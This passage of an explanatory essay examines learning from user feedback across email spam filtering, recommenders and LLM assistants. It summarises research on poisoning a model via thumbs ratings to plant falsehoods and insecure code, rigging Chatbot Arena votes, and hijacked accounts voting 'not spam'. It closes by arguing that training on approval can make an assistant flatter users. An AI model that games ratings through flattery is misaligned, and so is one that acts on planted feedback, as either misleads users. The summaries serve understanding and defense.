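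Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to work out what silence means in each case. Their example of feedback is copying an answer. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. If p is the chance that a user is satisfied and t the chance that the user would act on it, the chance of a copy is p × t. When the user copies nothing, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

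p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

If 80 percent of users are satisfied (p = 0.8) and 10 percent of satisfied users copy the answer (t = 0.1), as in a chat, a silent user has a 78 percent chance of being satisfied, so silence is almost no evidence either way. If t is 0.9, that chance drops to 29 percent, because most satisfied users would have copied the answer. The method trains one model to estimate p and another to estimate t, then counts each silent case as partly satisfied and partly dissatisfied.

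The researchers proved that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are right, which is hard to guarantee. A copy rate of 8 percent fits a p of 0.8 and a t of 0.1 as well as it fits a p of 0.1 and a t of 0.8. The researchers used existing ratings and simulated which users would react, so their tests don't show whether the method can tell these cases apart in practice.

### Reading the next message

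People who never touch the thumbs buttons may still write "that's not what I asked". In the Google study, Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each follow-up message. About 8 percent of all messages expressed a clear sentiment, 13 times the share of answers with a thumbs rating. The model's labels matched those of human judges on 75 percent of a sample.

Seven of those 8 percentage points were negative, whereas three quarters of Claude's thumbs ratings were positive. The two assistants have different users and tasks, but the way people give feedback probably contributes to the difference, because users have to complain to get a better answer and gain nothing from praise.

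Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations. They labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback, mostly negative, in more than half of users' later messages. A language model found only 36 percent of the feedback in the same conversations, and 61 percent of what it flagged was correct.

The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were praising the assistant for answering a request it should have refused. Training an assistant to repeat whatever drew praise could therefore make it easier to misuse.

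Liu and colleagues then trained two small models in several ways. These are the scores of one of them, Vicuna-7B, on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests from real users:

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Favor answers that drew praise over those that drew complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Imitate a stronger model's answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
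| Imitate its answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but the stronger model also reads the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the content of the complaints gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones, where the model did worse than with no training. The other small model also scored lower on WildBench when its training used the complaints. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

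Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation was at fault. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers that real users had complained about. A large model fixed the problem in 70 percent of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89 percent after reading it. For a small model, the figures were 26 and 53 percent. They then asked another language model to pick the better revision in cases where only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. It picked the one that had fixed the problem 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. It seemed to be swayed by improvements in style.

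This makes Liu and colleagues' poor results less conclusive, since a language model scored their benchmarks too. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without retraining a model, so they have not shown that better evaluation would reverse those results. Their automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem also agreed only weakly with a human reviewer on real conversations.

They also found that only 47.9 percent of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has stated a personal requirement. Training a model on that feedback would give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

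The researchers also compared detailed feedback with a bare statement that something was wrong, which conveys about as much as a thumbs-down. In a test with errors they had planted, the bare statement raised the share of problems fixed by 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. An explanation of how to fix the error raised it by 9 and 32 points.

### Asking a random sample of users

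People who stop after one message leave no follow-up to learn from. In the Google study, a third of the conversations ended this way, and the logs do not show whether those developers had what they needed or had given up.

A developer could instead do what Hotmail did, picking answers at random and asking the users who received them whether they were satisfied. Suppose it asks about 1,000 answers, and 600 users reply, 480 of whom are satisfied. The satisfied share of the whole sample must then lie between 48 and 88 percent, whatever the other 400 think. If the developer relies on thumbs ratings, and users rate 0.6 percent of answers, with three quarters of the ratings positive, the satisfied share could be anything from 0.45 to 99.85 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but an estimate based on thumbs ratings depends almost entirely on assumptions about people who did not click.

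Asking users for their opinion interrupts them, which is a good reason for a limit like Hotmail's, and a user who barely read the answer may make up an opinion to get rid of the question. But a small sample of responses can make the signals collected without asking more useful. If the sample shows that 80 percent of users are satisfied with a certain kind of answer, and 8 percent copy it, then about one satisfied user in ten copies such answers. That resolves the ambiguity in the method of Wang and colleagues, at least for that kind of answer.

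A sample of the assistant's actual answers still leaves out the ones it never gives. If an assistant always refuses a certain harmless request, nobody can rate a helpful reply to it, just as nobody can report a message that never arrived. For this reason, Hotmail's panel included mail on its way to the junk folder. A developer could likewise show some of the sampled users a second answer from a different version of the assistant and ask which they prefer.

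## Clicks cast to steer the system

A person who knows that a system learns from clicks may make a strategic click, one meant to change what the system does rather than to report an opinion of the message or answer in front of them. The woman who reported her gardening newsletter to get off the list made a strategic click.

A user may click only to change her own mail, but a spammer who presses "Not spam" on his own advertisement wants to change everyone else's. A provider should try to understand what the user meant and ignore the spammer's click. Some cases fall in between. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) mentions TikTok users who follow people and share their videos partly to influence other users' feeds, because they want to resist the suppression of marginalized groups. These users also like the videos.

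### Training one's own feed

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how 657 people used a music player, built for the study, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random regardless of what listeners did, so differences between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them. Half the listeners expected personal recommendations at the end, and the others believed that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some listeners that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They gave a third group no information.

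Listeners who thought ratings mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time did. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not. They also skipped through songs faster, presumably to give the algorithm more to learn from. Some listeners may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that cannot explain all of the results. People who read the instructions about listening time rated three fewer songs than the group with no information, even though those instructions did not mention ratings.

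The researchers also asked whether people did this on the apps they normally use, and about 47 percent described doing so. The figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers, and its results varied considerably over ten attempts. In the written answers, one listener said they hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another withholds likes from songs he enjoys so that one artist won't fill his feed. A third clicks "like" on videos he dislikes and "dislike" on videos he likes, to stay unpredictable.

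People may resort to such tricks because the direct controls are hard to find. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to change a TikTok feed, but that the option was "unintuitively buried in the interface".

### How much a strategic click reveals

The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song misstates the listener's opinion of the song but correctly signals that they want more punk. Suppose 100 people hear the song. Thirty like it, and another 20 dislike it but want more punk, so 50 press thumbs-up. If the company uses these clicks to recommend punk, it serves all 50 well, including the 20 whose honest ratings would have led it to recommend less punk. If it uses the same clicks to choose songs for a party playlist, it will conclude that half of listeners like the song, when only 30 percent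 do.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) uses a mathematical model in which the platform first commits to a way of learning and the user then decides how to behave. If their interests are similar enough and the algorithm stays the same, strategic behavior can help the platform by providing cues it would otherwise miss. But the data reflect only how the user behaves under that algorithm, so they can mislead the platform if it uses them to train a different one.

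Strategic clicks can also make people's tastes easier to distinguish. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* summarizes a model by Haupt and colleagues in which users choose their first clicks to influence later recommendations, and the platform ends up clearly separating different kinds of users. The effort falls mostly on people with unusual tastes. Someone who enjoys both jazz and chart hits may have to skip the hits for a while so that the platform does not classify her as an ordinary pop fan.

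The risk is greatest when comparing two systems. In their music study, Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may get more likes than the old one because users like its suggestions less and are clicking more to correct them. Companies normally adopt the algorithm that gets more likes, so they could choose the one users like less. A developer who compares two assistants by their thumbs ratings could make the same mistake.

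Correcting the data afterwards is difficult because people adapt their behavior for so many different reasons. Cen and colleagues instead recommend giving people less reason to adapt, for example by offering a choice of algorithms or better ways to give feedback. A separate unsubscribe button does this for email.

### Votes from hijacked accounts

Spammers who vote on their own mail are trying to influence the filter rather than express a preference. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes how spammers used bots to control large numbers of other people's webmail accounts, at first to send spam and later to vote as well. When spam arrived in a hijacked account, the bot marked it "not spam", so the machines that had sent it kept their reputations for longer and could go on sending.

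This was a real attack, which the researchers studied in four months of votes from a large webmail provider. Their clustering method, which groups accounts that behave alike, detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17 percent. It was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to find hijacked accounts that send spam.

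A hijacked account is hard to recognize by itself. It belongs to a real person, may hold years of ordinary mail, and its clicks look like an honest user's corrections of the filter's mistakes. But the accounts one spammer controls all serve the same campaigns. Ramachandran (2011) observes in *Mitigating spam using network-level features* that a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network.

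Suppose each honest user rescues mail from five senders a month, out of 100,000 senders whose mail ends up in spam folders. If users choose independently, only about one pair in 4,000 will have a sender in common, and almost no pair will have three. Two accounts belonging to the same spammer may easily share three or four. A group of a thousand such accounts is conspicuous even though each has voted only five times. The spammer could make the accounts less alike by spreading the votes over more of his machines, but then each machine would get fewer votes.

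Even a low false-positive rate affects many people when a provider checks millions of accounts. At a rate of 0.17 percent, the provider would wrongly flag 17,000 of 10 million honest accounts. That may be acceptable if the provider only ignores those users' votes, but not if it locks them out of their mail.

### Random and reversed labels

Attenberg and colleagues tested their filter, which combines shared and personal weights, against simulated malicious users. They used 75,419 messages from a public TREC collection instead of Yahoo's own mail, and gave random labels to the mail of 0, 20 or 40 percent of the recipients. The random labels made both this filter and a purely global one worse, but the filter with personal weights clearly did better when both had enough memory for their weights.

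The researchers noted that random labels are harder for such a filter to handle than consistently reversed ones. If a user labels all spam "good" and all good mail "spam", the filter can learn personal weights that reverse those labels, making each one as useful as an honest label. If the user labels every message by coin toss, the labels contain no information.

Reversed labels do more damage than random ones to a global filter that does not know who gave each label. If 40 of the 100 people who receive a spam message are malicious and label it at random, about 80 of the 100 labels will still be "spam". If those 40 all reverse their labels instead, only 60 will be.

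A careful spammer would do neither. He could use his accounts to report other people's spam correctly and misreport only his own, which would make them look like the accounts of reliable volunteers. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how a filter handles careless users than of how it would withstand a deliberate attack.

### What the defenses cost honest users

Suppose a filter wrongly sends a small church's newsletter to spam, and 200 members press "Not spam". On the same day, 200 hijacked accounts do the same for a pill advertisement. The provider wants to discount the hijacked accounts' clicks while still counting the church members' clicks.

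A spam filter could give more weight to people with a good track record. In a textbook version, if a share p of someone's past votes matched the final verdict, their vote gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Someone who matched 95 percent of the time counts about seven times as much as someone who matched 60 percent. But the final verdict usually reflects the majority's opinion, so church members who often want mail that most people dislike will end up with little weight, however honest they are. New users have no record, and a hijacked account keeps its owner's good record.

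The provider could also limit the influence of each account. Dekel and Shamir (2009), in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, do this with a support vector machine. Such a filter depends only on the training examples that it finds difficult, which are those near the border between spam and good mail or on the wrong side of it. If everybody labels honestly and in the same way, each person should supply a similar proportion of them. A liar supplies more, because his labels contradict everyone else's. The method therefore sets a limit for each person:

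average influence of the person's labels ≤ average influence of all labels + ε / (m√n)

Here m is the total number of labels, n is the number from that person, and ε is a setting. People with few labels get a larger allowance because their averages vary more by chance. In Dekel and Shamir's example, 40 people label 25 items each, and a quarter of the people are malicious. The probability that the limit affects none of the honest people is above 93 percent.

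That guarantee assumes that items are assigned at random, honest people label by the same standard, and most labels are honest. Email does not meet the first two conditions. The church members receive different mail from other people and judge it differently, so the method could wrongly classify them as dishonest. A per-account limit also does little to stop a spammer who controls a million accounts.

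Looking for coordinated votes works better against a million accounts, but the church members may look coordinated too, especially if the pastor has asked them all to mark the newsletter as not spam. The provider can compare the members' other votes with those of hijacked accounts. The members vote together for only one sender, whereas hijacked accounts vote together for one unrelated sender after another. Supporters of a political party would be harder to tell apart from bots, because they might all mark mail from the same dozen campaigns as not spam.

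All three defenses do less harm if the provider applies them only to the global filter. Each church member's click can then still take full effect in that member's own mailbox, where a spammer gains nothing by voting.

### Planting falsehoods through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user can plant a falsehood in a model through thumbs ratings. Spammers write the messages that their accounts vouch for, but users of an assistant can only rate what the assistant has written, so the attacker first has to get the model to write the falsehood. The attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may later repeat the falsehood to people who ask an ordinary question.

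The researchers tested this on small open models, mainly one called Zephyr-7B. They trained it on 2,000 examples of feedback, of which 200 were malicious. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the attacker wanted:

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag" | 5% | 51–65% | No clear effect |
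| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | not given | 53% | 60% |

On open questions, which are closer to how people use an assistant, the two false claims appeared in only 16 percent of answers even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious. The insecure code is more worrying because the model could already write it, so the ratings only had to make it more common. Hillel and colleagues also repeated the wag experiment with DPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons. They call the effects comparable, but the reported rates were only 11 percent for multiple choice and 5 percent for open questions.

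Adding honest feedback did little to protect the model. Even with 100 honest examples for every malicious one, it chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time in the multiple-choice test. Hillel and colleagues think honest feedback failed to counter the falsehood because most of it concerned other subjects. Similarly, a million honest reports about pill advertisements do not cancel a few hundred false votes for a fake bank alert. Having many honest users therefore gives little protection on subjects that few of them ask about.

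The experiments do not show that the attack would work on a commercial assistant. Given such prompts, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43 percent of the time, so the first step can work on a much stronger model. But the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings, and its developer may screen out suspicious ratings. The researchers warned major developers about the weakness and reported no case of anyone exploiting it outside an experiment.

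### Rigged model rankings

Strategic votes can also affect which assistant people consider the best. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. A user enters a request, two models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before learning the models' names.

Models have recognizable styles, so anonymity doesn't reliably stop people from favoring a particular company. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier based mainly on word counts could recognize a chosen model's answers with over 95 percent accuracy. An attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared. In a simulation with real past votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes and about 206,000 conversations, because the model seldom came up. Moving the lowest-ranked model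 up four places took only 381 votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting on matchups that don't include it. Arena calculates all scores together, using the same kind of formula that reward models use for comparisons. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for any of B's opponents lowers B's score and may put A ahead. In their simulations, hundreds of such votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

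Rankings are especially easy to change when the leaders are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change which model came first. In one case that meant 2 votes out of 57,477, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would probably change nothing. They recommend checking for unusual ratings, but an unusual rating may be an honest minority opinion.

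*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test with the same problem. The test compares each user's votes with those of typical honest users and flags anyone whose voting pattern would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. It would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest users with typical tastes, and those with unusual tastes would be more likely to be flagged.

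An attacker could evade the test by voting in line with the published ranking whenever the model they were targeting was absent. To catch this, the researchers suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who copies them votes differently from honest users. Larger inaccuracies make attackers easier to catch but make the ranking less useful. Requiring a login makes it harder to use many accounts, though it may change who votes and how.

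As of January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. A forum user claims to have rigged it and made money by betting on the result, but this is unconfirmed. The evidence of real attacks is much stronger for email, where the provider's own records contained the false votes. Existing detection methods had missed those votes, so the lack of confirmed cases elsewhere is not strong evidence that nobody has tried.

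## How senders shape the signals

A sender can influence a spam filter by lowering its own complaint rate, without casting any false votes. It can send better mail, so that fewer people object, or it can change who receives the mail and which messages the provider counts. Recipients may gain nothing from the second approach.

Gmail's limits leave senders little room for complaints. Google tells senders to keep their spam rate below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. For a message that reaches 10,000 inboxes, those limits are ten reports and 30. Google says any rate above 0.1 percent hurts delivery. A sender above 0.3 percent also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. In November 2025 Google began to enforce its sender rules more strictly. It now rejects some mail outright, but it lists rejection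 as a penalty for technical faults such as missing authentication, not for complaints.

Among other large providers, Yahoo has had bulk sender rules since 2024 and Microsoft has enforced its own since May 2025, according to Satish M's *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (2026). Delivery also seems to be getting harder. The share of messages reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 91 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 82 percent in the third, according to figures from the email company Validity cited in Alaa's *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*.

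### Better mail

Most of Google's advice to senders would also benefit recipients. Its *Email sender guidelines* tell senders to write only to people who signed up, to confirm each address before adding it, and to make unsubscribing easy. They also tell senders not to buy addresses or use sign-up forms with the box already ticked. Google suggests asking subscribers from time to time whether they still want the mail, and dropping those who never open it. If asked, the woman who had given up her garden could have left the newsletter without reporting it.

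Following this advice costs money, because anyone who leaves the list might have bought something. A sender that only needs to lower its complaint rate has cheaper options.

### Halving the complaint rate

Imagine a shop whose weekly offers reach 100,000 inboxes at one provider. Ten thousand of the recipients would rather not get them, but 9,400 of those never report anything. Each of the other 600 reports every second issue on average, so an issue draws about 300 reports, a complaint rate of 0.3 percent. The provider tells the shop who complained and, to keep the example simple, goes on delivering the offers to those people unless the shop removes them. The table shows what happens to the next issue:

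| What the shop does | Messages counted | Reports | Complaint rate | Unwilling recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 300 | 0.30% | 10,000 |
| Removes the 300 people who complained | 99,700 | 150 | 0.15% | 9,700 |
| Starts sending its 100,000 order receipts from the same domain | 200,000 | 300 | 0.15% | 10,000 |
| Asks everyone whether they want to stay, and half of the unwilling leave | 95,000 | 150 | 0.16% | 5,000 |

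The offers are the same in every row, and the last three complaint rates are almost identical. But asking subscribers stops unwanted mail for 5,000 people, removing complainers stops it for 300, and moving the receipts stops it for nobody.

Removing people who complain is still the right thing to do, and ClickZ called it best practice in 2008, but it also removes the people whose clicks gave the provider its information. If the shop does this after every issue and gains no new subscribers, its complaint rate keeps halving. Soon almost nobody on the list reports anything, although more than 9,000 people on it still don't want the offers. Removing complainers is harder at Gmail, which does not tell senders who complained.

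Google also has some protection against the receipts trick. It recommends that senders use a separate address for each kind of mail, and it can show complaints for each campaign as well as for the whole domain. But the sender chooses each message's campaign label.

Padding the list with abandoned addresses would do little to lower a sender's complaint rate at Gmail, because the rate counts only mail to "engaged" recipients. Google does not define "engaged" in its explanation of the rate, but the term presumably excludes accounts that nobody uses. To lower the rate this way, a sender needs recipients who appear active.

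### Fake readers

Google advises new senders to start with a small amount of mail to engaged users and increase it slowly, which marketers call warming up a domain. Warm-up networks imitate this process with software, using other senders' accounts as the engaged users. The accounts automatically open one another's messages, reply to them and move them out of the spam folder, although nobody reads the mail.

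Suppose a new sender writes to 50 strangers a day, and five open the message and one reports it. The sender then adds 150 messages a day to accounts in the network, which open everything. The share of messages opened rises from 10 to 78 percent and the complaint rate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, even though the strangers get the same mail as before.

These accounts help a sender only as long as the provider takes them for real readers. Like the hijacked accounts that voted "not spam", their weakness is that they have to act together. They mostly write to each other and answer almost everything they receive, so they don't look much like ordinary users.

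A sender can also ask real readers to click. Newsroom America reported that in October 2026 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, urged supporters to confirm that they wanted its emails, because clicks help show Gmail and Outlook that people want the messages. Supporters who do this are telling the truth, but people tired of the emails will probably ignore the request, so the extra clicks come almost entirely from the group's admirers.

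### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this kind of contest strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor, so the school could use it for admissions. But once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number no longer predicts much.

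The researchers describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant:

1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts a case x if f(x) = 1 and rejects it if f(x) = −1.
2. Contestant sees f and may change x into something else, written Δ(x), at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)).

If h(x) is the correct answer for the original case, the payoffs are

Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

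Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Contestant gains 2 units by going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (1), so it will change x only if the change costs less than 2. Jury moves first and has to choose f with this response in mind.

In email, the provider is Jury and the senders are Contestant. Suppose a good sender is one whose complaint rate would be below 0.3 percent without any tricks, and that lowering the visible rate by 0.1 percentage points costs 1 unit. A sender will then lower it by anything up to 0.2 points to get accepted. If the provider accepts visible rates below 0.3 percent, it lets in senders whose real rate is almost 0.5 percent. If it accepts only 0.1 percent or less, a sender with a real rate of 0.3 percent or more won't find it worthwhile to qualify, and the provider classifies everyone correctly. (I.e., a published limit stricter than the real standard can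 make up for the tricks.)

This hurts good senders too, because one with a real rate of 0.2 percent now has to spend 1 unit to get accepted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which Jury raises the passing mark from 50 to 52 because people can inflate their scores. People whose real scores are 50 or 51, and who deserve to pass, then have to inflate theirs as well.

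The stricter limit also works only if tricks are about equally easy for every sender. A shop that sends 100,000 receipts can easily use them to dilute its complaint rate, while a church that sends only a newsletter has no other mail to use this way. A stricter limit might then exclude the church and admit the shop.

Providers can reduce this problem by relying on signals that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer could make a message look more innocent by deleting its link to malware, but the message would then be useless to him. A classifier that accounted for what spammers lose by making such changes did better than a standard support vector machine, even when there was little gaming and the estimates of those losses were inaccurate.

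*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that the usual model assumes the people being classified know the classifier exactly. Gmail's senders know the complaint limits but not how much each signal counts. Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping a classifier secret a robust solution, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out the rules from the classifier's decisions.

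In their model, Jury's payoff depends on the correct answer for the original case, so every change counts as gaming. This is a limitation for email, because a shop that stopped writing to people who dislike its offers would still be judged as the sender it used to be. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) mentions separate research on "strategic improvements", in which the change also alters the correct answer. For the shop, asking subscribers whether they want to stay is an improvement and moving the receipts is gaming, a distinction that also applies to an assistant trained on ratings. Removing complainers is a little of both, since it halves the complaint rate but reduces the number of unwilling recipients by only 3 percent.

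### Campaign mail in Gmail's spam folder

Some senders dispute the signal instead of adapting to it. U.S. Republicans have argued for years that Gmail unfairly sends their fundraising mail to spam, and Google has replied that its filters learn from what users report.

The Republicans' main evidence was an experiment from the 2020 election. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, opened 102 new accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for mail from 236 candidates. In the accounts the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican mail to spam, compared with 8.2 percent of Democratic mail. Outlook and Yahoo filtered more of the Democratic mail. Outlook sent 95.8 percent of it to spam, compared with 75.4 percent of Republican mail, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic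 mail.

The researchers then compared messages from the two parties that were similar in format or topic. Gmail's gap narrowed for some topics but stayed above 40 points. In other accounts, they tested how much a user's own clicks could change the filtering. Reading the messages made almost no difference, but after the researchers moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox five times, Gmail marked only about 5 percent of Republican mail as spam.

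The untouched accounts had never reported anything, so Gmail must have classified their mail using information from elsewhere. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that it might have learned from voters who reported campaign mail. They saw no reason to believe that any provider had tried to influence voters.

Google (2022) relied on both points when it answered a Republican complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). It called users' preferences one of the most important factors in filtering, and said the study had ignored others, including the sender's IP address, domain and authentication. Iqbal and colleagues had considered IP addresses but left them out, because most of the mail on both sides came through large marketing services that a filter was unlikely to penalize. That doesn't answer the point about domains, since two campaigns can send nearly identical messages and still have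 very different complaint histories.

Google's explanation has weaknesses too. If Republican mail had been worse by every standard, Outlook and Yahoo should also have filtered it more than Democratic mail. And even if users' reports caused the gap, people who had signed up for a Republican candidate's mail were losing most of it because of other people's reports.

Some of those people may have reported the mail because they disliked the party, not because of the mail itself. In the comments on an article by Krebs on Security (2025), a computer security news site, one reader promised to flag every Republican message as spam from then on. Another, a Trump supporter who had donated through the fundraising platform WinRed, complained that it would not stop contacting them. If both press the button, Gmail gets the same label from a political opponent and a donor tired of the messages.

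### A pilot and a lawsuit

In September 2022 Google started a pilot program that exempted approved political campaigns from Gmail's usual spam detection and instead asked recipients directly whether they wanted to opt out. If they did nothing, the mail kept coming, according to Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter*. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) explains that only candidates' committees, party committees and leadership PACs (fundraising committees that politicians set up) could join. More than 100 committees took part before the pilot ended in January 2023, according to the email company Mailgun.

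This was a better way to learn what each person wanted than relying on strangers' reports. However, it treated not clicking as consent, which favors campaigns because most people never click on anything.

According to Google, the Republican National Committee (RNC) did not sign up. The RNC sued in October 2022, accusing the company of holding back its mail for political reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) reports that a district judge called the claims "pure speculation" and dismissed the case, and that the FEC dismissed the separate complaint. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit on January 16, 2026. It ruled that Google is not a "common carrier" under California law, a category that covers businesses such as airlines and taxi services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email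 Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court also refused to order Google to change anything because the RNC said the problem had stopped in October 2022.

Google therefore won on the law, but the rulings don't explain why Gmail had filtered so much more Republican mail in the experiment.

### Spamtraps and a blocklist

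The dispute resumed in August 2025, when Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, accused Gmail of suppressing messages with links to WinRed while letting through those with links to ActBlue, the Democrats' fundraising platform. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson then warned Google that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law. Google again replied that its filters use objective signals, such as whether people mark a message as spam, according to California Insider's *Google Rebuffs FTC Complaint Regarding 'Partisan' Gmail Spam Filters*.

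Two organizations that monitor spamtraps, addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail, told Krebs on Security that WinRed's messages hit their traps much more often than ActBlue's. At one of them, hits from WinRed rose nearly fourfold in the last week of July 2025. Unlike spam reports, these hits don't depend on what recipients think of the mail or the party it supports. Nobody uses a spamtrap to sign up for anything, so a sender who hits many of them has probably bought or harvested addresses, or failed to clean up an old list. But the Krebs article does not give the amount of mail each platform sent, and a platform that sends more will hit more traps even if its lists are just as clean.

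A later study supports part of the Republican complaint. Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, of the universities of Iowa and Alabama, estimated that filtering cost Republicans $117 million in donations in 2025 (Barrabi, *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, 2026). Between June 30 and September 15, first-time donations through WinRed were 75 percent below normal among users of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The period ended when Google stopped using a popular blocklist that, according to Barrabi, had been wrongly flagging the emails.

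If that is right, reports by Gmail users do not fully explain the drop. A drop at all three providers also makes a political decision by Google less likely. The dollar figure is the least certain part. It works out to about $820 for each of the 142,126 missing first donations, which seems high unless it includes money the same donors would have given later.

### Verified campaigns

In August 2026, less than three months before the midterm elections, Google announced a program for political senders that opened on September 8. Committees have to verify their identity and keep their complaint rate below 0.3 percent over a 14-day period, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (2026).

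It is unclear whether the program lets campaigns bypass the filters. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* argues that Google's documentation does not support calling it a bypass, since verification does not guarantee that emails will reach the primary inbox or avoid filtering. Mailgun could not find a clear technical explanation of what the program does instead.

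A spokesman for the Republicans' House campaign committee called the program "a real chance to fix" the problem. Josh Nelson, who runs a progressive advertising platform, objected that campaigns should follow the same rules as other bulk senders and write only to people who signed up. He said that both parties send unwanted mail but that Republicans had been far worse. Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026) describes the requirements as reasonable as written but raises concerns about possible loopholes and lax enforcement.

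The 14-day average could be one such loophole. If Google averages the daily rates, a committee could email loyal donors for 13 days with a complaint rate of 0.2 percent, then email people who never signed up on the last day with a rate of 1.5 percent, and still average 0.29 percent. The emails to donors would dilute the complaints, much as the shop's receipts do.

The program could still help settle the original argument. The parties' complaint rates are hard to compare as long as Gmail diverts more of one party's mail before anyone can report it. If verified mail from both parties reaches the inbox, the rates will show more clearly whether recipients object to one party's mail more than the other's. Amanda Elliott, a Republican digital strategist, called this a possible "put-up or shut-up moment" for people who had complained of bias. Outsiders could judge the result only if Google or the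 committees published the rates.

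## What happens when approval is the training target

A company that wants a lower complaint rate can send better mail, or it can use a trick that lowers the rate and leaves the mail as it was. Training an assistant on thumbs ratings can also go either way, and nobody has to think of the trick, because training can find it by trial and error. The case against using approval as a training target, meaning the quantity that training is supposed to raise, is a short argument:

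1. Users sometimes approve of answers that don't serve them.
2. Training on approval makes whatever earns approval more common.
3. So enough training on approval will produce behavior that wins good ratings without serving users.

Suppose users like an answer mainly for being useful and a little for being flattering. While the assistant still makes many mistakes, correcting them is the easiest way to raise its ratings, and users benefit. Once the remaining mistakes are hard to correct, adding a compliment is easier. Approval could therefore be a good training target at first and a bad one later. This argument assumes that nothing else in training discourages flattery, although developers normally use several rewards at once.

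### Approval without benefit

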